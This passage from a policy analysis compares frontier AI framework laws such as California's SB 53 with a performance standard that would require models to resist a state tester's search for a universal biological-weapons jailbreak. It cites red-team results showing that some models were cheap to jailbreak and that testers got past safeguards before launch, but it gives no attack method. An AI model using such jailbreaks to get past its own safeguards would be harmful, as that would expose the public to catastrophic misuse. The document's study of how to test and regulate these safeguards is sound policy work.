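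The counts give every commitment equal weight, so they can't show whether a framework became stronger. One promise to keep a filter running could matter more than ten promises to consider outside advice. Moving a commitment to another document also doesn't necessarily weaken it. For example, Anthropic moved some of its security audit commitments from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework, where SB 53 may make them easier to enforce.

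The change in the share of loosened commitments is probably too small to attribute to the law. Companies also had time to prepare before it took effect. xAI revised its framework in December 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, strengthening three commitments, adding five and weakening one. Zhu counts this revision among those made before the law took effect, though xAI may have made it because the law was coming.

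Another difficulty is that Zhu compared Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. The framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the old texts.

Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments to act even if competitors did not. In that explanation, it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in its 2025 list of changes that it might adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor, but it left out a new provision under which it would not ordinarily add safeguards to a model derived from one below its "high" risk threshold.

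A company's description of its own changes can also mislead. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. One level had previously described AI research accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version removed the number and the dates, and refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

xAI gave no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu studied. In one, in 2025, it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It made another after SB 53 took effect. If that revision materially changed the framework xAI publishes under the law, xAI should have published a justification within 30 days.

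When companies explained a revision, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from the explanation. Companies failed to identify 70% of the commitments they weakened but 52% of those they strengthened. SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not obviously helped. The share readers could not fully identify was 60% before January 2026 and 67% afterwards, though Zhu warns that the revisions are too few to draw conclusions about cause.

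These percentages depend on many judgements about wording. Claude models did much of the initial classification, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person classified the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, the percentages shifted by a few points, but the models still judged that most of the changes weakened commitments.

A company could solve the problem of unclear explanations by publishing a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment.

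### Better documents and stronger safeguards

SB 53 has affected what companies write, since Anthropic and OpenAI both produced new frameworks to comply with it. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and Zhu measured how the companies' written commitments changed. Neither study tested whether models became harder to jailbreak.

FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, when SB 53 applied to all four developers, still found large differences in their safeguards. xAI's model was very cheap to jailbreak, while those from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood the attacks. A developer covered by the law can therefore still have very weak safeguards. The law may nevertheless have had some effect, because xAI's safeguards might have been even weaker without it.

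A better study would run the same attacks on models from before and after January 2026. It would also need a comparison group, as in the study of mines. Smaller frontier developers might work as that group, because SB 53 does not require them to publish or follow a framework.

Suppose experts needed an average of 5 hours to jailbreak the large developers' models before the law and 9 hours afterwards, an increase of 4 hours. Over the same period, the average for smaller developers rose from 2 hours to 5, an increase of 3 hours. The smaller developers' progress suggests that safeguards were improving for other reasons, so the law might account for only 1 hour of the large developers' 4-hour increase.

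Even that estimate would be uncertain, because very few companies train models above the computing threshold while earning less than $500 million a year. These smaller companies may also copy the larger companies' safeguards, as Jin and Leslie suggested that the Los Angeles rules had influenced restaurants in nearby counties, which would make the comparison underestimate the law's effect. Researchers would also need access to the older models with their original filters, or reliable records of how those models performed, because developers retire models and change the filters on the ones they keep.

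## Framework laws and performance standards compared on the same cases

Nobody has yet measured what SB 53 has done for safeguards, but its text shows which developers the state could penalise. A performance standard would catch different ones. To see where they differ, compare SB 53 with a fuller version of the invented five-hour rule:

> Before a developer offers a frontier model to the public, a tester appointed by the state must spend five hours looking for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The tester has the same access as a customer. The state chooses the test questions and keeps them secret. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, the developer may not release the model.

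### Four developers under two rules

| Developer | SB 53 | Five-hour standard |
|---|---|---|
| Promises only to train its model to refuse, and does so. An expert can break the model in 10 minutes. | No breach. Anyone can read the weak promise, but the public learns about the 10 minutes only if somebody tests the model and publishes the result. Nothing has to change. | The model fails. The state knows before the release, and the developer must improve the safeguards first. |
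| Promises to release only models that withstand 60 hours of attack. Testers break this one after 52 hours, and the developer releases it anyway. | Breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The state may learn of it from the transparency report or an employee. The developer can strengthen its next model or lower its promise. | The model probably passes. The state learns only that it lasted five hours. Nothing has to change. |
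| Keeps its promise of 60 hours. A stranger finds a universal jailbreak a week after the release. | No breach, unless the framework promises protection after release. The developer doesn't have to tell the state, and nothing has to change. | No breach, because the test came before the release. Nothing has to change. |
| Has $400 million in revenue and a very capable model that an expert can break in 10 minutes. | No breach, because the company doesn't need a framework. Its transparency report can leave out safety tests, so the weakness may stay unknown. | The model fails. The state knows before the release. |

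SB 53 would let the developer that promises little keep selling its model indefinitely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, goes further and argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. That is probably an exaggeration, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk. A page rejecting all three might not count as a framework, although weak protocols would.

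Only the developer of the model that lasted 52 hours has broken SB 53, even though that model held out more than 300 times as long as the one that lasted 10 minutes. A court could keep the penalty small, and there is good reason to impose one, since published promises mean little if companies can miss them without consequence. But the developer's easiest response is to promise 50 hours next time. The weakness of the five-hour standard is that it gives developers no credit for protection beyond five hours, because a tester who stops then can't distinguish a model that would have lasted six hours from one that would have lasted 52.

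Neither rule helps much when a jailbreak appears after release. Legislators could apply the performance standard for as long as the model is on sale, but they would then need a different test. Any tester can repeat a published, working jailbreak in minutes, so a model that had withstood weeks of attack would fail as soon as one was published. A workable law would give the developer a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, to block the method or withdraw the model.

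The federal government used a different power, export controls, to similar effect in response to the Fable 5 jailbreak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, says the directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using Fable or Mythos. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and Americans for Responsible Innovation counts the lack of an emergency response among the law's main gaps.

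The small company fails the five-hour standard only because it covers every frontier model. Legislators could just as easily exempt small companies from a performance standard, or make every frontier developer publish a framework. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that is no reason to exempt a small company whose model is at the frontier.

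Neither rule covers models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which brings it under the strictest duties. A draft of SB 53 had a slower process. If less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal for addressing it. Legislators dropped that provision, but CSIS recommends that other US lawmakers consider a similar one.

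### The case for letting developers set the level

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good objection to a law that lists required filters, because a better kind of filter may appear next year. It has less force against a performance standard, which lets the developer change its filters at any time. But the required level can still go out of date. For example, five hours of expert work was a harder test before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) automated the search for universal jailbreaks.

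Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Developers surely know best how to build safeguards for their own models, but they are not always the best judges of whether those safeguards work. AISI kept getting past GPT-5.6's safeguards before its launch, even though OpenAI had searched for weaknesses itself. A state that wants to judge results needs similar experts and a legal right to test models, which AISI lacks.

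The third argument is that legislators don't yet know enough to choose a level. A five-hour limit written in 2024 would indeed have been a guess. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also aims to reduce material risks without neglecting innovation.

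But a performance standard also generates evidence, and that evidence would be easier to use because every model would take the same test, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own. The need for evidence is therefore a much better reason to make developers report comparable results than to let each of them decide how strong its safeguards should be.

Supporters of SB 53 don't regard it as sufficient. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The working group warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes. It cited the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and it wanted independent verification of AI companies' claims.

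However, stricter rules may not follow, because a law meant as a first step can become the model that other states copy. CSIS compared six state bills and suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. Illinois, with its audits, is a partial exception.

### The case for a binding level

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it has identified in a model already on the market. The objection is correct unless the company's own framework requires the reduction, and the company can change that framework. The group also quotes Governor Newsom, who said the law he had signed "does a little, not enough".

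The critics' second argument is that companies may have incentives not to restrain themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model publicly because the model could find security flaws, and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS says this decision shows both the promise and the limits of voluntary restraint. No authority could have compelled it, and another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. CSIS concludes that only a binding law can guarantee such restraint.

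The five-hour standard tests only for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, so it would not have stopped anyone from releasing a model like Mythos, which was dangerous because of its hacking skills. A framework has to address every kind of catastrophic risk in the statute, though it may address some of them badly.

The third argument is about who bears the risk. Wheeler's Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to make AI labs decide in the public interest. Under a framework law, a developer weighs the cost of stronger filters against its own losses if they fail. Most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not the developer's customers, and they have no say in how strong it makes the filters.

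Ordinary negligence law might let survivors sue, but a company may not have enough money to compensate thousands of people. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which after a jailbreak would be the attacker. A performance standard lets elected legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, choose the required level of protection before anyone is hurt.

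States could still set the standard too high or too low. CSIS cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warns that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards. If a state required a model to withstand every known expert for a month, it might ban every frontier model. If it required only 10 minutes, it would approve models that offer almost no protection, and developers could advertise that their models had passed.

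### Whether a fixed level would freeze a poor test into law

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues worry that legislators who act too early will entrench ineffective policies. The five-hour test could be ineffective from the start because its result depends partly on luck.

Suppose a tester is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in each hour of searching. If a model takes an average of *T* hours to break, its chance of passing a five-hour test is e^(−5/*T*). A weak model that takes 3 hours on average would pass 19% of the time, and a stronger one that takes 20 hours would fail 22% of the time. If the developer could retake the test, the weak model would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

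Three independent testers, with the majority deciding, would reduce these errors to about 9% and 13%. The state could also refuse a retest until the developer had changed its safeguards. Luck does give developers a reason to exceed the minimum. To have a 95% chance of passing a single test, a developer would need a model that takes about 97 hours to break on average.

A good test can also stop working as attackers get better tools and developers learn what it rewards. If the statute itself fixed the number of hours and the method, the state might be stuck with a useless test until legislators amended the law.

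Legislators could instead write only the duty into the statute and let a regulator set the test and revise it every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have this kind of power and suggests they base minimum safety measures on industry best practices. FAR.AI can similarly update its Minimal Standard for Safeguards by adding attacks as defences improve.

This answers most of the objection if the regulator is capable. New York's DIGIT would need many more staff to run such a test. A regulator may also revise the test too slowly, or weaken it under pressure from companies that would fail it.

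Framework laws can go out of date too. SB 53 itself sets the ten required topics, the computing threshold and the definition of a critical safety incident, so only the Legislature can change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks states can keep their laws up to date because many of their legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year. It is more worried about Congress, which can take years to update a law even when most people agree it should.

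### Mixed designs

Legislators can combine a framework law with a minimum standard. The RAISE Act as first passed was a framework law that would also "bar model releases that pose certain risks" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under that version, the developer whose model broke in 10 minutes would have had to persuade a court that its safeguards were appropriate.

Governor Hochul complained that this version was too vague. A regulator could address that by publishing a test and treating any model that passes as adequately protected, while letting a developer with an unusual safeguard offer other evidence. Companies would know in advance what was enough, and the state would not have to put every model through the same test.

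**Audits of effectiveness.** Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and assess the developer's internal controls. If the developer has not substantially complied with the act, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

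This would probably expose the developer that released a model after 52 hours of resistance. It would do nothing about the developer that promised little, because the audits check whether companies comply with "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). To cover effectiveness, the law would have to require the auditor to attack the model, or hire someone who can, and report how long the safeguards lasted.

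The EU's code of practice comes closer to this. Companies that sign it must use outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators. CSIS warns that penalizing auditors, as the Illinois and Michigan bills would, could discourage independent researchers from doing the work.

**Licensed verifiers.** The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to audit them. A new Virginia law requires state officials to study whether a similar system is feasible, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier could attract more clients. The government would need to check verifiers' work and revoke the licences of those that approve models others can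 easily break.

A related proposal would let the industry regulate itself under government supervision. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the AI industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

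An industry body could give every member the same jailbreak test and revise it without waiting for legislators. But companies with weak safeguards would help set the test. How demanding it was would depend on how much power the government had to reject the test and whether companies could refuse to join the body.

**Reporting measures set by a regulator.** The state could also leave developers free to choose their level of protection but make them all report it in the same way:

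> Each large frontier developer must publish how long an independent tester, using the state's test questions, took to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If the tester found none, the developer must publish how many hours the tester spent looking.

Buyers and officials could then compare the 10-minute model with the 52-hour one, and both would stay on the market. Such a rule would also give the state the results it needs to choose a sensible minimum later.

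### What regulators could add without a new statute

New York could probably introduce some common reporting measures by regulation. When the legislature rewrote the RAISE Act, it authorised DIGIT to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that facilitate safety and transparency. DIGIT could require developers to publish the hours, number of attempts and success rates of tests they have already run. It might also be able to require reports of universal jailbreaks that don't qualify as critical safety incidents.

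DIGIT's power to make a developer run a new test is less clear. The developer could argue that a duty to commission 60 hours of attacks goes beyond reporting. DIGIT could reply that developers can't report comparable figures without comparable tests, but a court might want clearer authority from the legislature.

A regulation setting a minimum level of robustness would be even harder to defend. DWT says DIGIT's parent department has broad rulemaking authority, but that authority is for implementing the act. In March 2026, the legislature removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, and a court would probably not let a regulator restore it.

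Regulators in California have much less discretion. Cal OES can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but SB 53 gives it no general power to add requirements. The baseline safety standards recommended in the November report from Newsom's office would therefore need a new statute to bind developers.

| Addition | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Common figures for tests already run | New statute | Regulation, probably |
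| Reports of universal jailbreaks | New statute | Regulation, possibly |
| A test set by the state, with published results | New statute | Uncertain |
| Independent audits of effectiveness | New statute | New statute, probably |
| A minimum level of robustness, or a ban on releasing models that fail | New statute | New statute, almost certainly |
| Framework duties for companies below the revenue threshold | New statute | New statute |

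DIGIT can at least ask for a new statute. Its annual reports must include any changes to the act that it recommends.
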